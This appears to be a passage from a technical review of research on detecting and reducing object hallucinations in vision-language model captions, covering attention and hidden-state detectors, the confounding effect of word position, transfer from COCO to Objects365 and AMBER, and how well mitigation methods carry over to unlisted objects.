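Here *A* is the attention weight from the object's token *t* to image token *i* in layer *l* and head *h*. Each layer has *H* heads, and there are *N* image tokens. A low total suggests a hallucination.

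PAS (prelim attention score) measures the attention that goes to the caption written so far. If the image and prompt take up the first *m* tokens, then:

$$\text{PAS} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=m+1}^{t-1} A^{(l,h)}(t,j)$$

PAS uses a single layer, the first by default. A high score suggests that the model is relying on its own text instead of the image.

A word's position alone can change both scores. If a head spread its attention evenly over 576 image tokens, 20 other prompt tokens and the caption so far, then after ten caption tokens, 95% of the attention would go to the image and under 2% to the caption. After 100 caption tokens, the figures would be 83% and 14%. Real attention is much less even, but the weights always add up to 1, so a longer caption can still reduce the share that goes to the image.

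The third signal is internal confidence, from Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues. It is the highest probability that the logit lens gives an object's name at any image token. Low confidence suggests a hallucination. The caption doesn't affect this score because it comes after the image tokens.

Other signals compare the word's hidden state with those of the image tokens, or patches. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Contextual Lens (CL) takes the highest similarity with any patch. GLSim, by Park and Li, combines a global and a local comparison:

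$$s = w\,\text{sim}(h_{\text{prompt}}, h_o) + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K}\text{sim}(h_i, h_o)$$

*h*ₒ is the hidden state of the object word, and *h*ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ is the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which serves as a summary of the whole scene. The logit lens selects the *K* patches that give the object's name the highest probability. A typical weight *w* for a LLaVA-1.5 model is 0.6.

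Park and Li give two examples of why they use both global and local similarity. One model invented a dining table at a birthday party. The table fitted the scene, so the global similarity was high, but no image patch matched it well. Another model invented a handbag in a picture of a motorcycle. The leather seat looked enough like a handbag to raise the local similarity, but the global similarity was low because a handbag didn't fit the scene.

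Finally, the simplest kind of trained probe gives each word a probability of being hallucinated:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here, *h* is the word's hidden state, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A probe will use anything in the hidden state that predicts the labels. That could include the word's position, or the category itself if some categories are hallucinated more often than others.

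Researchers usually compare these signals with two simple scores that need only the model's output. Negative log-likelihood is high when the model gave the chosen word a low probability. Entropy is high when the model spread its probability over many possible words.

### A word's position does almost as well

In the Princeton study, Chen and colleagues tested five internal-signal methods on captions that six VLMs wrote for 5,000 COCO images. They also scored each word by its position alone, treating later words as more likely to be hallucinated. Position had an average AUROC of 79.7, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The five methods ranged from 73.2 to 81.3, and only SVAR and PAS did better than position, by less than two points.

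Dividing a word's position by the caption's length raised the average to 80.5. This relative position beat every internal signal on both LLaVA-1.5 models, although it can't be computed until the caption is finished.

To test whether the methods respond to position itself, the researchers took objects from the fifth sentence of a caption onwards, deleted all the sentences before them and recomputed the scores. Because deleting sentences also removes their meaning, in a second version they replaced the sentences with neutral ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." A score that falls after deletion but not after replacement depends on position.

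Chen and colleagues oriented all the scores so that higher meant more suspicious. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attribute to position about 98% of the fall in PAS, 93% in SVAR, 67% in GLSim and 20% in CL. Internal confidence didn't change, as expected. Position had a smaller effect in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma 4, though SVAR and PAS still tended to depend on it.

The researchers then kept the captions and replaced each photograph with a plain grey image. A detector that relies on the image should now do no better than chance. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, internal confidence and the two output scores fell to chance or below, and CL and GLSim fell almost that far. SVAR and PAS hardly changed, so they had been separating correct from hallucinated words mostly without information from the photograph. In some newer models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, the attention scores did depend on the image.

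The researchers also used the grey image to sort the hallucinations. If the model still predicted the same object without the photograph, they classed the error as language-based. The internal signals outperformed the output scores on these errors but not on the rest, which depend on the image. This difference could matter a great deal outside COCO, for example when a model calls a house sparrow a finch.

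Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, which moved many hallucinations towards the start of the caption. The attention methods SVAR and PAS then scored close to chance, even though the photographs and categories were the same and the researchers compared only objects that appeared in both versions of a caption.

Some signals add information beyond position. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, a classifier that combined position with all seven scores had an AUROC of 89, six points above position alone. SVAR and PAS contributed almost nothing to this gain, while CL, GLSim, internal confidence and the output scores helped. But on Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma 4, SVAR and PAS helped considerably. These classifiers were trained and tested on COCO captions.

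### The same signals on Objects365

Chen and colleagues repeated the main experiments on 5,000 images from Objects365. The share of object words labelled as hallucinated rose in all six models, from an average of 21.4% on COCO to 38.8% on Objects365. The table gives average AUROC, and its last column is an estimate of how missing labels alone would change the COCO scores.

| Detector | COCO | Objects365 | COCO score adjusted for missing labels |
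|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 70.3 | 63.9 | 61 |
| Entropy | 71.9 | 64.4 | 62 |
| Internal confidence | 76.2 | 66.9 | 64 |
| CL | 73.2 | 61.8 | 63 |
| GLSim | 79.5 | 71.4 | 66 |
| SVAR | 81.3 | 70.1 | 67 |
| PAS | 81.2 | 68.6 | 67 |
| Position | 79.7 | 66.0 | 66 |

The estimate assumes that the models really hallucinated at the same rate on both datasets, and that the extra 17.4 points on Objects365 were real objects without labels. These would make up 45% of all the words labelled as hallucinated. If a detector scored them like any other real object, its measured AUROC would be:

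$$\text{measured} = 0.55 \times \text{AUROC} + 0.45 \times 50$$

For missing labels alone to explain the drop, annotators would have had to miss 22% of the real objects that the models mentioned. That is probably too many, as with THRONE's results on Objects365. Still, missing labels could account for nearly all of the drop in every row, so the lower scores are weak evidence that the signals work less well on new categories.

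The Objects365 results are also weak evidence that the signals work equally well outside COCO's categories. Chen and colleagues report that the methods' relative performance and their dependence on word position and on the image were similar on the two datasets. But a signal could detect hallucinations on both datasets just by tracking something correlated with them, such as a word's position in the description. A model asked to describe a picture in detail may well start with the large, obvious objects and mention the small ones later. If small objects are harder to recognise, later words will be wrong more often in photographs from any dataset. SVAR could then detect hallucinations on both COCO and Objects365 even if attention to the image had nothing to do with why the model made them.

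The results for Qwen3-VL-8B are more informative, because position almost stopped predicting hallucination. The model's hallucinations on Objects365 were less concentrated towards the end of the caption, and the AUROC of position fell from 73.9 to 56.8. SVAR fell only from 79.3 to 71.5, and internal confidence hardly changed (69.1 and 68.8). At least in this model, both signals seem to contain information about hallucination that position doesn't. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, SVAR did no better than position on Objects365 (72.1 and 72.9).

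But the detectors behind these results used different settings on the two datasets. For Qwen3-VL-8B, SVAR covers layers 2 to 21 on COCO and layers 10 to 35 on Objects365, and PAS moves from layer 14 to layer 34. GLSim's weight on the whole scene falls from 0.3 to 0.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.7 to 0.1 for Gemma 4. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can find similar signals again on a second dataset. A detector tuned on COCO might still perform worse when applied to unfamiliar objects.

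The averages also don't show which categories the signals work for. Objects365's list includes COCO categories such as people, chairs and cars as well as objects that COCO lacks, and every mention counts equally. A detector that worked on the shared categories and failed on the rest could still get a reasonable AUROC. Scoring the two groups separately would be a much better test.

The labels have the usual problems of word matching, though these seem to matter less here. Chen and colleagues left out "orange" from the start. In another check, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 remove words that didn't refer to an object in the picture, such as mentions of people who might enjoy an empty park. This removed 10% to 15% of the object words in captions from the three newer VLMs, but the methods' ranking and behavior changed little.

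### GLSim on the two datasets

GLSim has the highest average on Objects365, 5.4 points above position, but was slightly below position on COCO. Park and Li had also tested GLSim on 5,000 images from each dataset, with LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, and reported that it beat earlier detectors on both datasets by up to 12.7 points.

Much of GLSim's lead over position in the Princeton study comes from one model, Gemma 4, where GLSim scored 71.6 on Objects365 and position scored 56.2. GLSim led by only 2.5 points on the two LLaVA-1.5 models and was slightly behind on InstructBLIP.

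CL is closely related to GLSim but did badly on Gemma 4, scoring 53.9 on COCO and 40.3 on Objects365. The Objects365 score is below 50, which means that CL tended to rate real objects as more likely to be hallucinated than the hallucinated ones. Similarity between a word and the image patches is therefore not a reliable signal in itself. How well it works depends on the model, the layers and which patches are compared.

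Scores for GLSim also differ between papers. Chen and colleagues give it an AUROC of 83.5 on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of COCO images. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* gives 52.9 for the same model with the same layers, number of patches and weight. That paper limited captions to 128 tokens instead of 512, but caption length can hardly explain a gap of 30 points when the two papers' scores for SVAR are almost identical (81.1 and 80.9). The code probably differed, which is a reason for some caution about any single paper's ranking of detectors.

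### Training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another

That paper introduces a trained detector called CADMP, which looks at how attention to the image changes from layer to layer. It works in four steps:

1. For each layer, average the attention that a token places on each image patch over all heads, and scale the result so that it adds up to 1.
2. Measure how much this distribution changes between neighbouring layers.
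3. Find the biggest change, take the attention from the layer just before it, and cover the most attended 30% of the image in grey. Run the model again and record how much the probability of the same token falls.
4. Give all of these values to a small neural network that has trained on labelled examples.

The second step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the share of attention on patch *x* in layer *i*, the change is:

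$$K_i = \sum_x p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_{i-1}(x)}$$

If the attention stays the same, *K* is 0. If it moves from an even split between two patches to 90% on one of them, *K* is about 0.37. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, so the network receives 31 of these values. It also receives the token's probabilities before and after masking, and their difference. The researchers expected the probability of a correct word to fall more, because masking removes its evidence.

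On COCO captions, CADMP had an AUROC of 87.4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 81.8 for DHCP, an earlier detector that gives the attention weights from all layers to a neural network. The paper compares CADMP with six other methods but not with a baseline that uses only a word's position, so part of CADMP's score could come from position.

The transfer tests mostly avoid this problem because they use yes-or-no questions, where the answer comes straight away. The researchers trained the detectors on POPE's questions about COCO images and tested them on questions about PASCAL VOC, and the other way round. The fifth column gives CADMP's AUROC when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. The last column gives the result for entropy, which needs no training.

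| Model | Training → test | DHCP | CADMP | CADMP, same dataset | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE → VOC | 77.8 | 86.7 | 94.9 | 85.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VOC → POPE | 65.9 | 74.8 | 81.4 | 81.1 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | POPE → VOC | 78.9 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | VOC → POPE | 71.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE → VOC | 73.1 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VOC → POPE | 71.2 | 74.4 | 82.5 | 80.8 |

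CADMP transferred better than DHCP in all six tests, but it scored 4.5 to 10.2 points lower than when it was trained on the test's own dataset. In five of the six, it also did worse than entropy, a measure of the model's own uncertainty that needs no labels. A user with labels for one dataset would therefore usually have detected errors on the other better with entropy than by training on those labels.

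On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DHCP scored 65.9 on POPE after training on VOC, but only 60.7 after training on POPE itself. This is odd because a detector should normally do better on the dataset it trained on. DHCP's training may have been unstable, which would make DHCP a weak comparison for CADMP.

Testing a POPE-trained detector on VOC introduces new images but no new categories, because all twenty VOC categories are also on COCO's list. Training on VOC and testing on POPE does introduce COCO categories that VOC lacks, and CADMP's AUROC was lower in that direction. But POPE was also the harder dataset for CADMP when it was trained and tested on the same questions, so the lower scores may not be due to the new categories.

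### New kinds of error

AMBER's yes-or-no questions cover three kinds of error: absent objects, wrong attributes (such as colour, number, size or state) and wrong relations between objects. The CADMP researchers tested the detectors they had trained on POPE with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each kind.

| Test on AMBER | DHCP, trained on POPE | CADMP, trained on POPE | CADMP, trained on AMBER | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
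| Objects | 70.2 | 73.2 | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Attributes | 72.5 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 79.0 |
| Relations | 50.4 | 66.4 | 73.1 | 55.4 |

The results on relations are the best evidence that CADMP's signal extends beyond absent objects. Entropy was only slightly better than chance and DHCP was at chance, while CADMP reached 66.4 without training on any relation errors. CADMP is still far from reliable, since it would rank a correct answer as more suspicious than a wrong one about a third of the time.

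For attributes, CADMP's 76.7 is close to its score after training on AMBER but slightly below entropy's. CADMP receives the answer's probability as one of its inputs, so it may have learned mainly that uncertain answers are more often wrong. That would be useful for many kinds of error but would be little evidence of what they have in common inside the model. When the researchers tested the attention changes and the probabilities separately on COCO captions, the attention changes did much better. Repeating that comparison on AMBER would show which part of the detector transfers.

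The result for objects is more surprising. CADMP was trained on errors about absent objects, yet its score fell by 13.9 points, the largest loss in any of its transfer tests. The unfamiliar categories on AMBER's longer list could be responsible, but so could its different photographs, and the paper doesn't separate the objects that are on COCO's list from those that aren't. The tests on VOC suggest that new photographs lower a detector's score even when the categories stay the same.

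### When an unusual object looks like an error

Some signals are likely to confuse rare objects with hallucinated ones because of how they work. The method described in *CLOSE* includes a novelty signal, which compares a word's hidden state *h* with those of object words from earlier captions and finds the ten most similar ones from other images:

$$S_2 = -\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\cos(h,h_j)$$

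A high value means that the word's hidden state is unlike anything in the memory, which the method treats as a sign of hallucination. But it could also mean that the object is uncommon. Suppose two mentions of the same object have a similarity of 0.9 and mentions of different objects have 0.6. A correct "chair" is matched with ten other chairs and scores −0.9. A correct "accordion" is matched with the only three other accordions and seven different objects, so it scores −0.69. A hallucinated chair with a slightly unusual hidden state might score −0.85, so the method would treat the correct accordion as more likely to be a hallucination than the invented chair.

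A longer list makes this more likely because the memory starts small. *CLOSE* begins with captions of 200 COCO images or 100 AMBER images. At the rate LLaVA-1.5-7B names listed objects, the COCO captions would contain about 670 mentions, or about eight for each of the eighty categories. The AMBER captions would contain about 380, or just over one for each of the 337 categories. At first, most AMBER objects would have too few earlier mentions for a fair comparison, whether or not the model was right about them. The memory grows as the method processes more images, but the rarest categories would take longest to gather enough mentions.

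The paper's tests fit this explanation. *CLOSE* uses the novelty signal and three others to train a classifier on hidden states without human labels. Removing the novelty signal made the classifier worse in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset but better in two, both on AMBER. This is only indirect evidence, because removing two of the other signals also helped in one AMBER case each. A direct check would compare how often the signal flags real objects from rare and common categories.

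How well the signal detects hallucination also depends on the model. On COCO images, its AUROC was 0.71 for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 0.53, close to chance, for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Another of the four signals, which measures how far the hidden state has drifted from the image, showed the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.51 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.72 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The classifier as a whole still performed fairly well on AMBER's longer list of objects. *CLOSE* reports AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.92 on COCO for four models, and each model scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower on AMBER. Hidden states therefore contain usable information about objects outside COCO's list. But each dataset had its own classifier, so the result doesn't show that one trained on COCO would work on AMBER. Common objects could again account for much of the score.

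### Testing cause on rare objects

Rare objects raise a further problem for these detectors because their names are often longer. A VLM might split "corkscrew" into "cor", "ks" and "crew", and most of the methods would take their score from the first token, "cor". Internal confidence would then measure how strongly the image suggests any word beginning with "cor", including "corn". On COCO captions, CADMP did slightly better with the first token than with the last or with an average of all tokens. But COCO's names are mostly short and common, so the first token may not be the best choice for longer names like "corkscrew".

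The confirmed absences in LVIS would allow a more careful test. Researchers could fix a detector's settings on COCO, then ask the model about LVIS objects outside the eighty categories, using questions of the same form so that position can't help predict errors. They would need enough errors for the comparison, because with 50 hallucinated mentions and 500 correct ones, an AUROC of 75 is uncertain by about eight points either way, which is more than GLSim's average lead over position on Objects365.

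A signal that predicts hallucination outside COCO's categories may still not reflect its cause. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change something inside the model. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues did this for COCO's categories by subtracting objects' directions from the image tokens. This removed mainly hallucinated objects, apparently because the model represents them more weakly than real ones.

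The same experiment could come out differently with objects outside COCO's categories, such as guitars and corkscrews. A model that has seen few corkscrews may represent even a real one only weakly, so subtracting the corkscrew direction would remove correct mentions about as easily as invented ones. A weak representation would then be as much a sign that the object is rare as that it is hallucinated. If the edit still removed mainly the invented corkscrews, the explanation based on COCO's categories would have much stronger support.

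## Whether mitigation methods reduce hallucinations outside the list

In one COCO photograph of a kitchen, Qwen3-VL-8B described a small black appliance as "possibly a coffee maker or toaster". The photograph showed neither, but CHAIR counted only the toaster as a hallucination. The mitigation method in *CLOSE* blocked "toaster", then blocked "oven" and "microwave" as replacements, and the model wrote "blender". Blenders are among the eleven categories that COCO's team left without outlines, so CHAIR's count fell from one hallucination to none, even though the caption still suggested two appliances that weren't there.

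Any method that developers tune or score on a fixed list could have this problem. A method can also improve its score by removing only the listed errors. Zohrabi and colleagues train a probe on CHAIR's labels, use it to mark suspicious objects in a finished caption, and have GPT-5 delete the marked ones. GPT-5's instructions forbid adding objects, so this method shouldn't replace a toaster with a blender. It cut Qwen3-VL's CHAIRs from 24.8% to 12.2% with no loss in F1. But CHAIR can't measure whether hallucinations of unlisted objects, such as lamps and mirrors, also became rarer.

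### How CLOSE checks each object

VLMs often deny their own hallucinations when someone asks about them directly. In *CLOSE*, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated. The method, also called CLOSE, puts this question to the model while it is still writing:

1. **Build a memory.** The model captions 100 to 200 unlabelled images, and the method stores its internal values for each object it names.
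2. **Ask about each object.** When a new caption first names a listed object, the method asks the model, "Is there a X in this image?" The model sees the image but not the caption, and the method records the probability of "yes", *p*.
3. **Score the hidden state.** A linear classifier gives the word a second score, *s*. No person labels its training examples. Four internal signals rank the stored mentions, and the classifier learns to treat the most suspicious 12.5% as hallucinated and the least suspicious half as real.
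4. **Combine the scores.** The method converts both scores to ranks within the memory, from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average.
5. **Roll back.** If the combined risk is too high, the method deletes the word, bans every listed spelling of that object and lets the model continue from there. After repeated refusals in the same sentence, it goes back to the start of the phrase, and eventually cuts the sentence short or deletes it.

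The combined risk is:

$$r = 0.7\,R(1-p) + 0.3\,R(s)$$

*R* is the rank. If a toaster's "no" probability is higher than 90% of those in memory and its hidden-state score is higher than 60%, its risk is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. The user chooses what share of mentions to refuse, such as 35%, and the method sets the threshold to match. The method uses ranks because models differ greatly in confidence. Refusing 35% of mentions based on the raw "yes" probability would require a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

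The hidden-state score is meant to catch hallucinations that the model still affirms when asked, but most of the improvement comes from asking the question. On COCO, refusing 35% of Qwen3-VL-8B's mentions cut hallucinations from 313 to 21 with the question alone and to 14 with both scores. These figures exclude the colours, verbs and negations that CHAIR's script wrongly counts as objects.

Banning a word can lead a model to name the object another way. Models wrote "hand bag" for "handbag" and misspelled "banana", so the method also has a table of alternative names and spellings. Before the researchers restricted the output to English letters, Qwen3-VL-8B named a banned object in Chinese in 83 of 1,004 captions.

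Some of the improvement on COCO came from deleting accurate words. Claude Opus 5.5 had compared the 313 hallucinations with the images in two passes, and it did the same for the 14 that remained:

| Verdict | Original captions | With CLOSE |
|---|---|---|
| Absent, according to both passes | 58 | 0 |
| Absent, according to one pass | 41 | 2 |
| Word used in another sense | 114 | 1 |
| Present, or on the boundary of a category | 74 | 10 |
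| Unclear, or other disagreement | 26 | 1 |

Of the 299 hallucinations that disappeared, 177 (59%) were in the third and fourth rows, so they probably weren't invented objects. For example, the method may query the model about a boat because "vessel sink" contains the word "vessel". A correct "no" can then remove the right word for a washbasin from the caption. The paper reports that captions lost 15% of their real objects, but that figure covers only objects in COCO's labels, so it wouldn't include the washbasin.

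### The same method with a short list and a long one

*CLOSE* also tested what happens to objects that the method doesn't check. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 AMBER images that they hadn't used in development. They compared the original captions with two versions of the method, both set to refuse 35% of mentions. One checked only AMBER's list of 337 objects. The other also checked 21,451 WordNet nouns. The researchers selected these automatically, choosing nouns whose most common meaning is a concrete thing, such as a tool, animal, food, body part or lake.

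Claude Opus 5.5 judged 9,403 image-noun pairs from the three sets of captions, without being shown which version a noun came from. The table counts only nouns that it judged the same way in both passes.

| Captions | Hallucinated, on AMBER's list | Hallucinated, not on it | Real, on the list | Real, not on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 159 | 153 | 2,778 | 2,972 |
| CLOSE, AMBER's list only | 0 | 210 | 2,002 | 2,938 |
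| CLOSE, WordNet vocabulary | 2 | 7 | 2,311 | 2,035 |

With AMBER's list alone, the method removed every listed hallucination, but unlisted ones rose from 153 to 210. The total fell by about a third, from 312 to 210. A benchmark that used only AMBER's list would have shown a 100% reduction.

Unlisted hallucinations rose by 57, with a 95% interval of 29 to 85, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The captions also named slightly fewer real unlisted objects, so the increase didn't come from naming more unlisted objects overall. The error rate for unlisted objects rose from 4.9% to 6.7%. The model reportedly replaced some listed objects with unlisted ones, as when it changed a toaster to a blender. Other errors may have come from the new text the model wrote after a rollback.

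With the WordNet vocabulary, hallucinations fell from 312 to nine, but the captions also lost 24% of their real objects, which fell from 5,750 to 4,346. They lost 32% of the real unlisted objects and 17% of the real listed ones. The loss of listed objects was smaller than with AMBER's list alone, because the method's refusals were now spread over many more words.

Much of the loss of real objects comes from refusing 35% of mentions. Only about 5% of the objects in the original captions were hallucinated, so a refusal rate that high has to remove many real ones. On 100 development images, refusing 20% of mentions with the WordNet vocabulary cut Qwen3-VL-8B's hallucinations from 85 to 18 and its real objects by only 10%.

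The same development images give some idea of how much the increase in unlisted errors varies. Here, Claude Opus 5.5 judged each noun once.

| Model | Method | All hallucinations | Not on AMBER's list | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 75 | 18 | 483 |
| | AMBER's list, 30% refused | 29 | 25 | 441 |
| | AMBER's list, 40% refused | 36 | 33 | 418 |
| | WordNet, 30% refused | 7 | 0 | 422 |
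| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 85 | 47 | 1,273 |
| | AMBER's list, 20% refused | 58 | 53 | 1,223 |
| | AMBER's list, 35% refused | 49 | 49 | 1,093 |
| | WordNet, 35% refused | 5 | 1 | 990 |

When the method checked only AMBER's list, a stricter setting raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's total hallucinations from 29 to 36. For Qwen3-VL-8B, unlisted errors barely changed at the 35% setting but rose by more than a third on the 500 new images. The counts are small, but unlisted errors never fell when the method checked only the list.

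This is a single study, in which the researchers tested their own method, and no people checked the images. Errors by the model judge are unlikely to explain the increase from 153 to 210, because the judge wasn't told which captions it was reading and would have made similar mistakes on all of them. The final count of nine is less reliable. CLOSE removes mainly objects that the VLM marks as absent on a second check, so the remaining errors tend to be objects it still marks as present, and the judge may make some of the same errors. The count also leaves out 277 pairs on which the two passes gave opposite verdicts, and another 2,014 where at least one pass was inconclusive or didn't classify the word as an object.

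Another test used 100 photographs of scenes from MMBench, a general VLM benchmark, excluding any from COCO. With the WordNet vocabulary, hallucinations fell from 77 to 3, and mentions of real objects fell by 24%. This suggests that the method also works on photographs from outside COCO, but the researchers didn't test the short list for comparison.

Nobody has run the equivalent test with COCO's eighty categories. These categories cover fewer of a caption's words than AMBER's list does, so the model would have more unchecked words to switch to. The size of the effect could also depend on the method. CLOSE bans names outright, which may encourage substitution more than changing the model's attention would.

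### MOCHa: training without an object list

Ben-Kish and colleagues avoid the list altogether. Their method, MOCHa, trains a captioning model by reinforcement learning. The model writes captions, a formula scores each one, and training makes high-scoring captions more likely. The score for a caption *c* is:

$$r(c) = \alpha\, r_f(c) + (1-\alpha)\, r_a(c) + \beta K(c)$$

The first term rewards fidelity. A language model trained to compare sentences estimates the probability that the generated caption contradicts each human caption of the same image. The average of these probabilities is *p*, and the reward is 1 − 2*p*. If people wrote that a man is using a laptop and the captioning model writes that he is talking on a phone, *p* might be 0.9 and the reward −0.8.

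Fidelity alone would favour captions like "a man in a room", which contradict almost nothing. The second term, for adequacy, therefore measures how similar the caption is in meaning to the human ones. The third term penalises captions to which the trained model assigns a much higher probability than the original model did, which helps keep the writing fluent and varied. Ben-Kish and colleagues set α to 0.5. Rewarding only fidelity made the captions worse in general, and rewarding only adequacy didn't reduce hallucinations.

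This formula treats all words alike, so a guitar matters as much as a chair. But a hallucination doesn't always contradict the human captions. If they mention only a man and a laptop, an invented lamp contradicts nothing in them, so the fidelity reward may not penalise it. MOCHa doesn't depend on COCO's list of categories, but it still trains on COCO's photographs and captions.

Ben-Kish and colleagues compared MOCHa with TLC-A, an earlier method that targets the objects on CHAIR's list. They scored both methods with CHAIR and with OpenCHAIR, their own open-vocabulary benchmark.

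| Method | BLIP-Large, CHAIRi | BLIP-Large, OpenCHAIR | BLIP-2, CHAIRi | BLIP-2, OpenCHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 19.2% | 1.7% | 17.0% |
| TLC-A | 1.9% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 17.0% |
| MOCHa | 2.1% | 18.3% | 1.4% | 16.6% |

TLC-A reduced CHAIR scores by 17% and 24% but didn't change OpenCHAIR for either model. MOCHa reduced CHAIR slightly less, but it also lowered OpenCHAIR a little. TLC-A would have looked like the better method if only CHAIR had been measured.

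OpenCHAIR probably understates MOCHa's effect, because its judge flags many real objects as hallucinated. Corrected for the judge's errors, the hallucination rate falls with MOCHa from about 9.3% to 8.3% for BLIP-Large and from 6.8% to 6.4% for BLIP-2. The relative reductions are 11% and 7%, compared with 9% and 18% on CHAIR. MOCHa's benefit therefore seems to extend to unlisted objects, but it is small, and the BLIP-2 difference could be due to chance. Both models are old and write one short sentence per image, so the results may not carry over to a VLM that writes 300 words.

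TLC-A evidently reduced errors involving listed words and left other errors about as common as before, at least on this test. The short-list version of CLOSE, by contrast, made unlisted errors more common.

### Gains on COCO and on AMBER

For most other methods, the closest available test is AMBER, which has its own photographs and a longer object list than COCO's. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) puts results on the two datasets side by side, combining published scores with its own runs of the methods. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a different set of methods. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the unmodified model's score before each arrow. Hallucination rates are per object, and coverage is the share of annotated objects that the captions mention.

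| Method | COCO hallucination rate | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA | 15.4% → 14.6% (−5%) | 7.8% → 7.3% (−6%) | 51.0% → 49.6% |
| DoLA | 15.4% → 14.1% (−8%) | 7.8% → 7.6% (−3%) | 51.0% → 51.6% |
| VCD | 15.1% → 15.8% (+5%) | 7.6% → 9.7% (+28%) | 49.3% → 51.6% |
| HA-DPO | 15.4% → 11.0% (−29%) | 7.8% → 6.7% (−14%) | 51.0% → 49.8% |
| EOS | 15.4% → 12.3% (−20%) | 7.8% → 5.1% (−35%) | 51.0% → 49.1% |
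| REVERSE, mild | 15.4% → 10.3% (−33%) | 7.8% → 6.0% (−23%) | 51.0% → 52.2% |
| REVERSE, strict | 15.4% → 6.1% (−60%) | 7.8% → 4.0% (−49%) | 51.0% → 26.9% |
| MRGD | 15.1% → 4.5% (−70%) | 7.6% → 3.4% (−55%) | 49.3% → 52.4% |

The first three are widely used decoding methods, which change how a model picks words without retraining it. OPERA adds a penalty while the model searches for the best caption, and DoLA compares the predictions of different layers. Both had small gains on COCO. OPERA's gain was about the same size on AMBER, while DoLA's nearly disappeared.

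VCD, which contrasts the original image with a noisy copy, made captions worse on both datasets, more so on AMBER. Mañas and colleagues compared it with always picking the most likely next word, whereas VCD's developers had compared it with random sampling. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) also found VCD worse than always picking the most likely word when LLaVA-1.5 wrote short captions for COCO images. But the scores collected in Wu and colleagues' table show a slight improvement (15.4% to 14.9%), so the evidence on VCD is mixed even for COCO's categories.

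HA-DPO retrains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and EOS retrains it to discourage overlong descriptions. REVERSE, from Wu and colleagues, trains a model to mark low-confidence phrases, then has it rewrite them. MRGD, from Mañas and colleagues, generates 30 candidates for each sentence and keeps the one that a separate scoring model rates highest.

Most of the gains are smaller on AMBER, often by about a quarter to a half, but only VCD makes the model worse. The benefits therefore aren't limited to COCO's photographs or its eighty names. The smaller gains could mean that some of the benefit is specific to COCO, which is plausible for REVERSE, whose training data is an altered version of LLaVA's, much of it built on COCO images. But hallucination rates before mitigation are also only half as high on AMBER, so the errors there may be harder to remove.

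The model can matter more than the dataset. Wu and colleagues found that on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, REVERSE's mild setting lowered the hallucination rate by 14% on COCO and 3% on AMBER. DoLA raised it by 15% on COCO and 26% on AMBER.

None of these AMBER results shows what happened to unlisted objects. The short-list version of CLOSE would also have scored very well on AMBER, because AMBER's scorer ignores the same words that the method didn't check. There is often even less evidence for steering methods. *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (2025) reports that its method, VISTA, improves CHAIR results by about 40%, and it tests yes-or-no answers with POPE's COCO questions.

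### Shorter captions and lost objects

A method can greatly lower CHAIRs by making captions mention fewer objects, without making the model more accurate about any object. Suppose each object in a caption has a 5% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others. With twelve objects per caption, 46% of captions contain an error (1 − 0.95¹²). With six objects, 26% do. CHAIRi is 5% in both cases.

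In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, a steering method called VTI lowered CHAIRs from 53% to 36% and made captions 18% shorter, but it didn't improve CHAIRi. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports that its method shortened captions from 61 words to 30 and reduced the share of labelled objects they mentioned from 78% to 70%. The paper concludes that the method reduces object hallucination as measured by CHAIR but doesn't improve captions in every respect.

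Shorter captions can also lower CHAIRi. Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, so a method that cuts off the end removes a larger share of them than of the correct ones. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) controls for this by keeping only the first 64 tokens of every caption. Its steering method, CAS, still had a much lower CHAIRs than the unmodified model on all four VLMs tested, and its F1 was no lower. Shorter captions therefore can't explain all of the gains from steering.

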